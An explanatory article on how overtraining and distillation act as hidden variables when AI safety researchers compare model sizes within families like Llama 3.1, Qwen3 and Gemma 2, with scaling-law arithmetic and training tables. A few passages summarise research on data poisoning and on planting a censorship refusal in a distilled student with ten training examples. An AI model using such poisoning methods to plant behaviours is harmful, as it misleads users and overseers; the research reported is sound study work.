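# Overtraining and distillation as hidden variables in model-size comparisons

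## Model families and what a size trend assumes

Developers of large language models tend to release them in families, which are sets of models in several sizes released together under one name. Meta's Llama 3 family runs from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 also come in a range of sizes. The largest model in a family is the flagship.

AI safety researchers use model families to study whether a problem gets better or worse as models grow. They measure how often each member of a family misbehaves and compare the results by size. The change in a measured behavior as parameter count rises is the size trend, and researchers often use it to guess how models that nobody has built yet will behave. The guess is reasonable if the members differ only in size. In Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, they differ in at least two other ways: how much text the developer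 trained each one on relative to its size, and whether a larger model in the family helped train it.

### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model's size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over a large amount of text. If the model assigned the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. If it assigned a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

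Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous corpus, mostly web pages. The model learns its grammar, its facts and many of its undesirable behaviors at this stage. A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not yet act like an assistant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 models, uses "post-training" for everything the developer does afterwards. This includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, and preference training, which shifts the model toward whichever of two answers to the same request people preferred. Most deliberate safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse requests for help with a crime, also happens during post-training. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, whether the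 developer does it or someone who downloaded the model.

### The compute-optimal rule

Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a compute budget of C operations can choose any combination of N parameters and D tokens for which 6ND = C. The developer can use that budget to train a bigger model or to train on more tokens. Until 2022 most developers chose the bigger model, and most of the largest models were trained on around 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

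Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind to find out what the best split was. One of their three methods was to fit the final loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. With the budget fixed, doubling N halves D, so the second term shrinks while the third grows. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss, where one percent more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as one percent more tokens. Under all three methods, parameters and tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of the budget,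 so a developer who doubles the parameters should double the tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters should get about 20.2 billion tokens and one with 10 billion about 205 billion, or some 20 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind tested the rule at scale with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same amount of compute as that of the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam of academic subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

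Later studies give mixed support to the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. The parameter counts in the original analysis were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reran the fits under each reading and got about 20 every time. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used different training data and reports a best ratio of 10 to 12. The most serious challenge is *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the formula above with one in which size and data interact. Its best ratio falls as the budget grows, reaching 20 to 40 tokens per parameter at 2×10^25 operations, about half of Llama 3's flagship budget. The older formula, fitted to the same runs, gives about 380 at that budget.

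Small models in a family are trained on far more tokens per parameter than any of these estimates. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), five times the highest estimate. Pretraining a model far past the compute-optimal token count is called overtraining, and developers do it on purpose.

Developers overtrain small models to reduce the computation needed to run them. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) counts six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token the model reads or writes in use, so a smaller model saves computation on every token it processes. In the paper's example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to handle 2 trillion tokens over its life. Serving that demand takes 5.2×10^22 operations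 with 13 billion parameters and 2.8×10^22 with 7 billion. The smaller model needs extra pretraining to match the larger one's quality, but it still saves 1.7×10^22 operations overall, or 17% of the total for training and use.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test whether small models stop improving as they are trained on more text. They found no ceiling. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter in their smallest model (150 million parameters), though each further gain took far more text than the last.

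### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, either from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. Within a model family, the teacher is usually a larger sibling. Distillation generally passes on the skill the developer wants, but the teacher's output carries other traits as well. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained students only on a teacher's correct answers to science and reasoning questions. In most of their teacher-student pairs, the students also moved toward that teacher's readiness, or reluctance, to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal.

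### Making a size trend

To measure a size trend, researchers pick a model family, measure one behavior in every member, plot the results against the logarithm of parameter count, and read off the slope. On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios are equal distances, so going from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion covers the same distance as going from 35 billion to 70 billion.

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, supply numbers to try it on. They ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 models and gave each model an overall score. Four members of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family came out like this:

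| Parameters | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 59.0 |
| 4 billion | 73.4 |
| 9 billion | 74.9 |
| 27 billion | 76.3 |

The best-fitting straight line through these scores rises 11.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but the trend bends. The rate is about 21 points per tenfold increase between the two smallest models and 3.5 from 4 billion to 27 billion. Deniz and colleagues interpret the bend as a minimum size for learning complex safety behavior, after which size matters little. They may be right, but the bend might also reflect something else that the developer did differently for the smallest model, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

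Size trends are most persuasive when researchers compare two of them. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 18 open models write plans for robots. The share of plans that achieved the goal rose 26.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, while the share that avoided danger, whether or not the plan worked, rose only 4.5 points. The researchers concluded that bigger models look safer on such tasks mainly because more of their plans work.

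Those 18 models came from several developers, which is a weakness. According to *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), a pooled comparison "confounds parameter count" with differences in pretraining data, tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and architecture. That study therefore repeated its analysis within single families to keep those factors roughly constant. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a statistical model with a separate baseline and slope for each family, on the grounds that models in a family share similar architectures and resources.

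Using released model families also saves researchers the cost of pretraining. Pretraining the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8×10^25 operations, far more than any university could run, but the whole family is free to download. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight families on data with a few harmful examples mixed in, using at most four graphics cards at a time.

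Researchers who use existing model families can't control which sizes exist. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses Qwen2.5, whose largest member is 147 times the size of its smallest, but also OLMo-3, which has two base sizes, and Ministral-3, which has three. Any two points lie on a line, so a family with only two sizes can't show that a trend is nonlinear. Even Qwen2.5 has gaps. Four of its six members in the brain study have under 10 billion parameters, and the correlation with size depends heavily on the other two.

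Published trends also disagree with one another. Larger models learned harmful behavior from poisoned data faster in most of the families that Bowen and colleagues tested, but the trend was reversed in Gemma 2. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds no consistent effect of size, though larger models were easier to attack in most open families. Some of this disagreement is surely because the studies measure different behaviors, but we would also expect it if the families differ in something besides size that the researchers did not record.

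A size trend assumes that nothing else relevant varies between the models, but papers rarely state this assumption. Deniz and colleagues do, writing that the models within each family they compare share architecture and post-training and "differ only in size". This is close to true of architecture, and a single developer's tokenizer, code and data pipeline probably vary little within a family. The problem is that models in a family can differ in how long they trained and which model, if any, they were distilled from.

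### Behavior that a model inherits

Training differences matter most for behaviors that nobody set out to teach. These include inherited safety behaviors, which are safety-relevant tendencies that a model picks up from its pretraining text or its teacher model rather than from its own safety training. A chatbot's refusal to explain bomb-making is not inherited if its developer trained it to refuse.

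TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, which appear in their pretraining text. With no worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla answered 43.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 29.5%. Both are plain pretrained models, but Chinchilla is smaller and was trained on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute its higher score to better modelling of the pretraining data. DeepMind also changed the optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and the tokenizer slightly between the two, so the extra text may not be the whole explanation. A size trend drawn through this pair would ignore these differences and suggest that size makes models less truthful, with scores falling by about 23 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

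Stereotyped associations have the same source. DeepMind also tested both models on Winogender, in which a model must identify which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. In some sentences, the right answer goes against the usual gender of an occupation. For female pronouns, Gopher did 9.1 points worse on those sentences than on the ones that fit the stereotype, and Chinchilla did 5.8 points worse. For male pronouns, the gap was 17.5 points in both models. The average toxicity score of unprompted text was similar, at 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla. So extra tokens per parameter can change one inherited behavior considerably and leave a related one almost unchanged.

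The third example is a refusal habit that comes from a teacher. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 declines to answer, or gives a stock political statement, on certain topics that are sensitive in China. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 examples for distilling reasoning skill, added ten questions about Taiwan, each ending in the same refusal sentence, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. The student then censored its answers to 98.5% of the Taiwan test questions. The six students that DeepSeek itself distilled from R1 and released censored at most 0.3% of about 10,000 prompts that R1 censors. A student can evidently pick up a teacher's refusals from a handful of examples, and can miss them almost entirely if the training set leaves them out.

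### The two hidden variables

A hidden variable in a size comparison is something that changes with size within a model family, affects the behavior being compared, and is left out of the comparison. One example is the number of training tokens per parameter. If a developer trains every member of a family on the same corpus, the smallest model gets the most tokens per parameter, even if the developer doesn't intend it. In Llama 3, the extra training was deliberate. Meta's report calls the flagship approximately compute-optimal and says that the company trained the smaller models "much longer than is compute-optimal".

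Distillation is the other hidden variable. According to the same passage of the report, Meta used the flagship to improve the smaller models during post-training. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give in when a user pushes back, and compares Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It cautions that the three share a parent model, so the differences between them understate what separate training runs at those sizes might show.

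## How many tokens each parameter was trained on

A model's tokens per parameter is its number of pretraining tokens divided by its number of parameters. A token counts each time the model trains on it, so training on the same corpus twice doubles the ratio. The table lists the ratio for four model families, with T for trillion and B for billion.

| Model | Tokens ÷ parameters | Tokens per parameter |
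|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15T ÷ 8B | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15T ÷ 70B | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6T ÷ 405B | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18T ÷ 0.5B | 36,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18T ÷ 7B | 2,571 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18T ÷ 72B | 250 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36T ÷ 0.6B | 60,000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36T ÷ 4B | 9,000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36T ÷ 8B | 4,500 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36T ÷ 32B | 1,125 |
| Qwen3 235B | 36T ÷ 235B | 153 |
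| Gemma 2 2B | 2T ÷ 2.615B | 765 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8T ÷ 9.242B | 866 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13T ÷ 27.23B | 477 |

The Llama figures come from Meta's technical report, where Meta refers to Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, as Llama 3. The Qwen3 figures come from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the Gemma 2 figures come from Google's report, *Gemma 2* (2024). The same three Gemma token counts appear in Google's *Gemma* (2024), a model card (the summary a developer publishes alongside a model). The Qwen2.5 rows are the least certain. Alibaba writes that it collected twice as many tokens for Qwen3 as for Qwen2.5, which implies about 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The rows are based on the assumption that every Qwen2.5 model trained on all of them.

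### One corpus for every size

Alibaba pretrained every Qwen3 model on the same 36 trillion tokens, and Meta appears to have used about the same 15 trillion tokens for every Llama 3.1 model, so tokens per parameter are roughly inversely proportional to model size in both families. Llama 3.1 405B has 51 times as many parameters as the 8B model and was trained on about one forty-ninth as many tokens per parameter. Qwen3 0.6B was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the compute-optimal figure of 20 and 392 times the figure for the Qwen3 flagship.

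Developers do this because training a small model on the full dataset takes relatively little compute. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the 8B Llama on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2×10^23 operations, under 2% of the flagship's total. Stopping early would save Meta very little compute and leave it with a worse model.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scaling with Collapse* that tokens per parameter often decline with model size in public families, though they trained their own family, Celerity, at fixed ratios. The small models in these families have also moved further from compute-optimal training over time. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, put Llama 2's 7B model at 290 tokens per parameter. Its 8B successor was trained on more than six times as many per parameter.

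Meta's Llama 3.1 flagship, by contrast, is close to compute-optimal. To choose its size, Meta pretrained test models of up to 16B parameters, using at most 10^22 operations on each, and found the best split between parameters and tokens at each compute budget. Extrapolating to the flagship's budget gave a 402B model trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, and the model Meta built was trained on 39. A size trend fitted to the Llama 3.1 models therefore runs from a heavily overtrained small model to a compute-optimal large one.

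### Total and active parameters

Qwen3's flagship is a mixture-of-experts model, which holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each token. The flagship has 235B parameters, of which 22B are active on any one token. A smaller Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model has 30B parameters, of which 3B are active.

| Model | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
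|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Qwen3 235B | 153 | 1,636 |

Counting active instead of total parameters changes the order of the models. By active count, the flagship is smaller than the ordinary 32B model and has had more tokens per parameter. Neither count is clearly the right one, because the compute needed to train and run a model depends on its active count, while the memory it takes up depends on its total. Both mixture-of-experts models have 128 experts and use eight per token, so an average expert trained on about one token in sixteen, or 2.3 trillion of the 36 trillion. Alibaba reports that its mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as ordinary models with five times their active parameter count. On that basis, the 30B model is closest in performance to Qwen3 14B, which neither its total nor its active count would suggest.

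### Gemma 2's nearly flat ratio

Google trained the larger Gemma 2 models on more tokens. The 27B model has ten times as many parameters as the 2B model, but tokens per parameter fall only from 765 to 477. The 9B model has the highest ratio of the three.

Even that order depends on what counts as a parameter. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Gemma has a large vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and embeddings make up 23% of the 2B model's parameters but only 4% of the 27B's. Without embeddings, the 2B, 9B and 27B models were trained on 988, 961 and 499 tokens per parameter, which puts the 2B slightly ahead of the 9B. Either way, the ratios for the two smaller models are too similar to explain much of a difference between them. The bigger difference within this family is that Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation and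 the 27B without a teacher.

Google writes that it trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models on more than 50 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. But at 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal number is 52 billion for the 2B model and 185 billion for the 9B model, so Google used 38 and 43 times as many. Leaving out the embeddings raises these multiples to 49 and 48. Elsewhere in the report, Google treats 500 billion tokens as ten times the compute-optimal number for a 2B model, which implies that the 2 trillion tokens it used were 40 times that number. Both multiples would exceed 50 if the compute-optimal ratio were 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates. On any of these figures, Google heavily overtrained both models. It also trained the flagship on about 24 times the compute-optimal number, so no Gemma 2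 model is comparable to Llama 3.1 405B in this respect.

### What the extra tokens buy

Google turned to distillation because it thought extra tokens were a poor bargain. By its account, the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than 1 to 2 percent. For Llama 3.1, the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 allows a rough estimate of what the extra tokens bought. With their published coefficients it is

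L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The fraction with N is the size term and the fraction with D is the data term. The next table gives both for the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models. It shows the data term twice, once as if Meta had trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter and once at the actual token counts.

| Model | Size term | Data term at 20 tokens per parameter | Data term at actual counts |
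|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.175 | 0.299 | 0.084 |
| 405B | 0.046 | 0.100 | 0.083 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the 8B model would train on 160 billion tokens and the 405B model on 8.1 trillion. The 8B model's loss would then be 0.33 higher than the 405B model's, with 0.13 from the size term and 0.20 from the data term. The two models actually trained on almost the same number of tokens, so the data terms cancel, leaving only the 0.13 from the size term.

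Loss is an average of logarithms, so these gaps convert to ratios of probability. With a gap of 0.33, the 8B model typically gives the correct next token 72% of the probability that the 405B model gives it, and with a gap of 0.13, it gives 88%. According to this formula, Meta's extra tokens closed about 60% of the gap in loss between its smallest and largest models, which makes the two much more alike than their sizes suggest.

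### How far the formula holds

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to about 16B parameters, trained on up to about 500 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 25 times that many parameters, and Meta trained it on 31 times that many tokens.

The original fit also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of the original data points from the colors in a published figure and repeated the fit. Their coefficients fit the data better and differed most from the originals in the data term. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding the published coefficients added more error. The corrected formula gives a Llama gap of 0.26 at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.13 at the actual token counts. Because the size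 term hardly changes, the two formulas give similar results for the models Meta released, but they give different estimates of how much worse the 8B model would have been with less training.

Gadre and colleagues ran the most direct test of such formulas on overtrained models. They trained 104 models on three datasets, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted a version of the formula to five of the smallest models, only one of which was overtrained, and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. The prediction was off by 0.7%. On a loss of 2, that error would be 0.014, or about a tenth of the remaining Llama gap. They also found that when the ratio is held fixed, the part of the loss that training can remove falls with compute at about the same rate, whatever the ratio. On logarithmic axes, overtraining therefore shifts the curve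 but barely changes its slope. Models in the same family that were trained at different ratios lie on different curves, and a line drawn through them follows none of those curves.

A ratio of 640 is well below Llama 3.1 8B's 1,875, and even further below the ratios of the small Qwen3 models. Sardana and colleagues tested ratios up to 10,000 and found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the effect of additional tokens at extreme ratios. If that applies here, the 8B model gained less from its 15 trillion tokens than the 2022 formula predicts, and the true gap to the flagship is more than 0.13.

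Videau and colleagues offer a reason for the overestimate. In the 2022 formula the two terms simply add, so going from 160 billion tokens to 15 trillion lowers the loss by 0.215 whether the model has 0.6 billion parameters or 400 billion. In their measurements, scaling size and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would predict. A small model gets less out of extra text. They express this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k, which is below 1 in their fits:

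L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With the coefficients from their own training runs, the same increase in tokens lowers the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters by 0.26, but lowers the loss of a model with 0.6 billion by only 0.10. The coupled formula also predicted held-out runs better. On overtrained runs, at 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, its average error was 0.42%, against 1.94% for the formula that adds the terms. But on the data from 2022, the fitted k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas did about equally well. The strength of the interaction seems to depend on the data and the training setup.

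Here is the predicted loss gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B under four sets of coefficients. Videau and colleagues fitted their formula once to a public set of 404 training runs and once to 134 runs of their own.

| Fit | Gap at 20 tokens per parameter | Gap at actual counts | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.13 | 61% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.13 | 49% |
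| Videau and colleagues, public runs | 0.32 | 0.17 | 46% |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.54 | 0.32 | 41% |

The losses were measured on different text, so the share in the last column is a better basis for comparison than the gaps. It ranges from 41% to 61%, which suggests that overtraining removed about half of the loss gap that would have separated the two models at a constant ratio.

Even that may be too precise. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) showed that very different coefficients can fit the same runs equally well. They applied the standard 2022 fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, including the ones Meta used to plan Llama 3, and then searched for other coefficients that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest budget in the data, the predictions of how much compute a given loss would take differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending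 on the dataset. Meta's flagship used 3,800 times the compute of its largest test run. Four fits that roughly agree are some reassurance, but they share similar assumptions and could all be wrong in the same direction.

Loss is also only a rough guide to behavior. Gadre and colleagues used it to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 standard tests. For one of their training datasets, the predicted average was within 0.05% of the true average, but the prediction for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was off by 26%. They did not study post-trained models. Halving the loss gap between two models probably narrows the gap in their average ability, but it may not change the gap in a particular safety behavior, or may even widen it.

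### What the published counts leave out

The first table lists 15 trillion training tokens for the 8B and 70B Llama models. This is Meta's figure for the whole corpus ("about 15T"), and using it for each model assumes that the model went through the corpus once. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a ratio of roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8B model, which implies the same count. Google, citing Meta, says the latest small models needed "up to 15T" tokens. That is consistent with this count, but also with any smaller one.

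Other published figures conflict. Google writes that Gemma 2 27B trained on two-thirds less data than Llama 3 70B. That would put the Llama model at 39 trillion tokens, more than twice Meta's entire corpus, so it is probably a mistake. Meta gives 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2, but Gadre and colleagues give 290 tokens per parameter for the 7B model, which implies 2 trillion.

Errors in the token count have little effect on predicted loss at these ratios, because each extra token lowers it very little. If Meta actually trained the 8B model on only 5 trillion tokens, its ratio would be 625 instead of 1,875, but the gap in predicted loss to the flagship would rise only from 0.13 to 0.16 by the 2022 formula. The error matters more to a researcher who uses the ratio itself to explain a safety behavior, because the ratio would be wrong by a factor of three.

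Alibaba is clearer about which models trained on what. Every Qwen3 model went through three stages: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion weighted toward science, code and reasoning, and then hundreds of billions from long documents. These add up to roughly the headline figure of 36 trillion. Alibaba's wording is loose enough that the total could be off by a few percent either way, but that makes no practical difference at 60,000 tokens per parameter.

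The ratio counts all tokens equally, even though some are repeats. To reach Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, DeepMind went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but used only 13% of its computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues limit their scaling results to models trained on their data no more than once, so a repeated token may help less than the formula predicts. Meta made Llama 3.2's models of 1 and 3 billion parameters by cutting down larger trained ones, so the ratio leaves out the text that the larger models had already learned from.

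Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs, code and other text for the Qwen3 corpus. Every Qwen3 model therefore learned partly from the output of older Qwen models before any deliberate distillation, and the smallest ones trained on the most of that output per parameter.

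## How smaller members are distilled from larger ones

A developer can distill a teacher model into a smaller student during pretraining, after pruning the student from a larger model, or during post-training. In pretraining, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities at every position in ordinary text. A pruned student does too, but it starts with some of the larger model's weights. In post-training, the student usually trains on answers the teacher generated, and sometimes on the teacher's probabilities for answers the student generated itself.

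### Matching a teacher's probabilities in pretraining

Google pretrained Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models by logit distillation and its 27B model from scratch. Logits are the raw scores that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary and then converts into probabilities. In ordinary pretraining, each position in the text has a one-word target, with probability 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. For the two students, Google replaced that target with the probabilities that a larger model gave to every possible token. At each position, according to *Gemma 2*, the student minimizes

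−Σ P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c)

Here c is the text so far, the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, and P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to x. If the teacher put probability 1 on the actual next token, this would be the ordinary pretraining loss.

Suppose a document contains the sentence "She poured the milk into a bowl", the student has to predict the last word, and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

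| Token | Student now | One-word target | Teacher's target | Push from one-word target | Push from teacher's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| cup | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| bowl | 0.10 | 1 | 0.15 | +0.90 | +0.05 |
| shoe | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The push on a token is its target probability minus the student's current probability for it. It shows which way a training step moves the token's logit and how strongly, relative to other tokens. Training on the one-word target raises "bowl" and lowers everything else, and it lowers "glass" more than "shoe", even though a glass is a sensible place for milk. Training on the teacher's target raises all three sensible words and lowers only "shoe".

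In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the next word in the document. Over many documents, these targets average out to how often people write each word in that context. In distillation, the teacher supplies an estimate of that average at every position, so the student learns more from each token. Google's stated aim was to "simulate training beyond the number of available tokens". But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher gives too much probability to a popular misconception, so does the student's target, even where the document is correct.

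In this example, the student's loss against the teacher's target is 1.35. The lowest possible loss is 1.14, which the student would reach by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly. The difference, 0.20, is the KL divergence from the teacher to the student, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The lowest possible loss depends only on the teacher, so minimizing the loss also minimizes the KL divergence.

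Google ran a few small experiments to measure how much the teacher helps. It trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. The model's average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 from scratch and 67.7 with the teacher. Google then kept the 7B teacher and varied the size of the student. The next table gives each student's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.

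| Training | 200M | 400M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| Distilled from a 7B model | 21 | 17 | 15 |

The distilled 400M model did as well as the 1B model trained from scratch, so distillation had about the same effect as using 2.5 times as many parameters. It lowered the loss by 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13 for successively larger students. *Gemma 2* concludes that the gain remains at larger sizes, which seems right. But the perplexities are rounded to whole numbers, so we can't tell from them whether the gain increases.

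Google also compares the new 2B model with its predecessor in the first Gemma family, which was trained without such a teacher and on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 44.0 to 50.0. Google credits distillation for the gain, but it also changed the architecture between the two families, so the small experiments are better evidence of distillation's effect.

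Google chose a 7B teacher for the experiments to imitate its planned distillation "from 27B to 9B", so the 9B model was evidently distilled from the 27B. On the same eight benchmarks, the 9B averages 70.2 and the 27B 74.4. Some of that closeness must come from distillation, but measuring how much would require a 9B model trained from scratch, which the family doesn't include.

In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google says that it trained all four sizes of Gemma 3 with distillation, even the 27B flagship. The teacher must therefore come from outside the family, unless a smaller model taught the flagship. A full target would need a probability for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary at every position. Google instead samples 256 tokens per position, favoring those to which the teacher gives high probability, then sets the rest to zero and rescales the sampled probabilities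 to add up to 1. If the sample in the milk example missed "shoe", the student's target would be 0.53 for "glass", 0.32 for "cup" and 0.16 for "bowl".

All four Gemma 3 models were distilled from a teacher, so they don't differ in whether they were distilled. They may still differ in the ratio of teacher size to student size. If all four had the same teacher, that ratio was 27 times as large for the 1B model as for the 27B.

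### Pruning a larger model and then distilling

Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) describes how the company made the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B in a single round of structured pruning. This method removes whole blocks of a network, such as layers or rows of weights, instead of scattered individual weights. Meta then continued pretraining to recover the performance lost in pruning, using the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets for each token. According to Meta's model card, generating these probabilities took 86,000 GPU hours, about 9% of the total for the two models.

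Meta doesn't explain how it chose what to cut. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, give a full recipe for a similar job. Working at NVIDIA, they cut Llama 3.1 8B down to about 4.5 billion parameters in the following steps:

1. They fine-tuned the 8B model on about 100 billion tokens of their own data, because they had no access to Meta's corpus and a teacher works less well on unfamiliar data.
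2. They ran 1,024 samples of text through the model and ranked its components by how strongly they responded.
3. They deleted the lowest-ranked components. In one version they made every layer narrower, reducing the width from 4,096 to 3,072. In another they kept the width and removed 16 of the 32 layers, choosing the block of layers whose loss did least damage on a reasoning test.
4. They trained what was left on 94 billion tokens, using only the 8B model's probabilities as the target and ignoring the actual next token.

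In a separate experiment, Sreenivas and colleagues tested what pruning and distillation each contribute. A pruned model started out much better than one with random weights, and training it on the teacher's probabilities then worked better than ordinary training. A student made this way benefits from both the larger model's weights and its probabilities.

This makes the student's token count ill-defined. Meta's model card gives "up to 9T" pretraining tokens for Llama 3.2, but the parent had already trained on about 15 trillion. The next table shows tokens per parameter with and without the parent's tokens.

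| Model | Tokens after pruning | Tokens per parameter, after pruning only | Tokens per parameter, with the parent's 15T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | up to 9T | 7,300 | 19,500 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | up to 9T | 2,800 | 7,500 |
| NVIDIA's 4B from Llama 3.1 8B | 94B | 21 | 3,400 |

NVIDIA's model is almost exactly compute-optimal if the count leaves out the parent's tokens, and heavily overtrained if it includes them. Neither count is satisfactory. The first ignores the text that shaped the student's starting weights. The second treats the student as if it had trained on 15 trillion tokens at its present size, when it was part of a larger network and the researchers discarded almost half of what that network had learned to store. The teacher's own training also matters. Llama 3.2 1B learned from the probabilities of a 70B model, and those reflect another 15 trillion tokens that neither count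 includes.

The ratio of training tokens to parameters also stops predicting quality for distilled models. Sreenivas and colleagues also pruned Mistral NeMo, a 12B model from the French company Mistral, to 8.4 billion parameters. They trained the pruned model on 380 billion tokens, or 45 per parameter, compared with 1,875 per parameter for Llama 3.1 8B. The pruned model scored 69.5 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3.

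The choice of what to cut from the parent model also affects performance. NVIDIA's two versions of the 4.5B model have the same parent, teacher, size and token count. The narrower one scored 41.2 on a test of grade-school math problems and 42.9 on TruthfulQA, while the one with fewer layers scored 16.8 and 38.2. A researcher who recorded only each model's size, token count and teacher could not explain these differences.

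Llama 3.2's two larger models, at 11B and 90B, raise a different problem because some of their parameters do nothing in a text-only comparison. Meta made these models by attaching image-processing parts to Llama 3.1 text models. It left the language model's own parameters unchanged while training the new parts, to preserve the text abilities. Meta trained none of the four Llama 3.2 sizes from scratch.

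### Teachers in post-training

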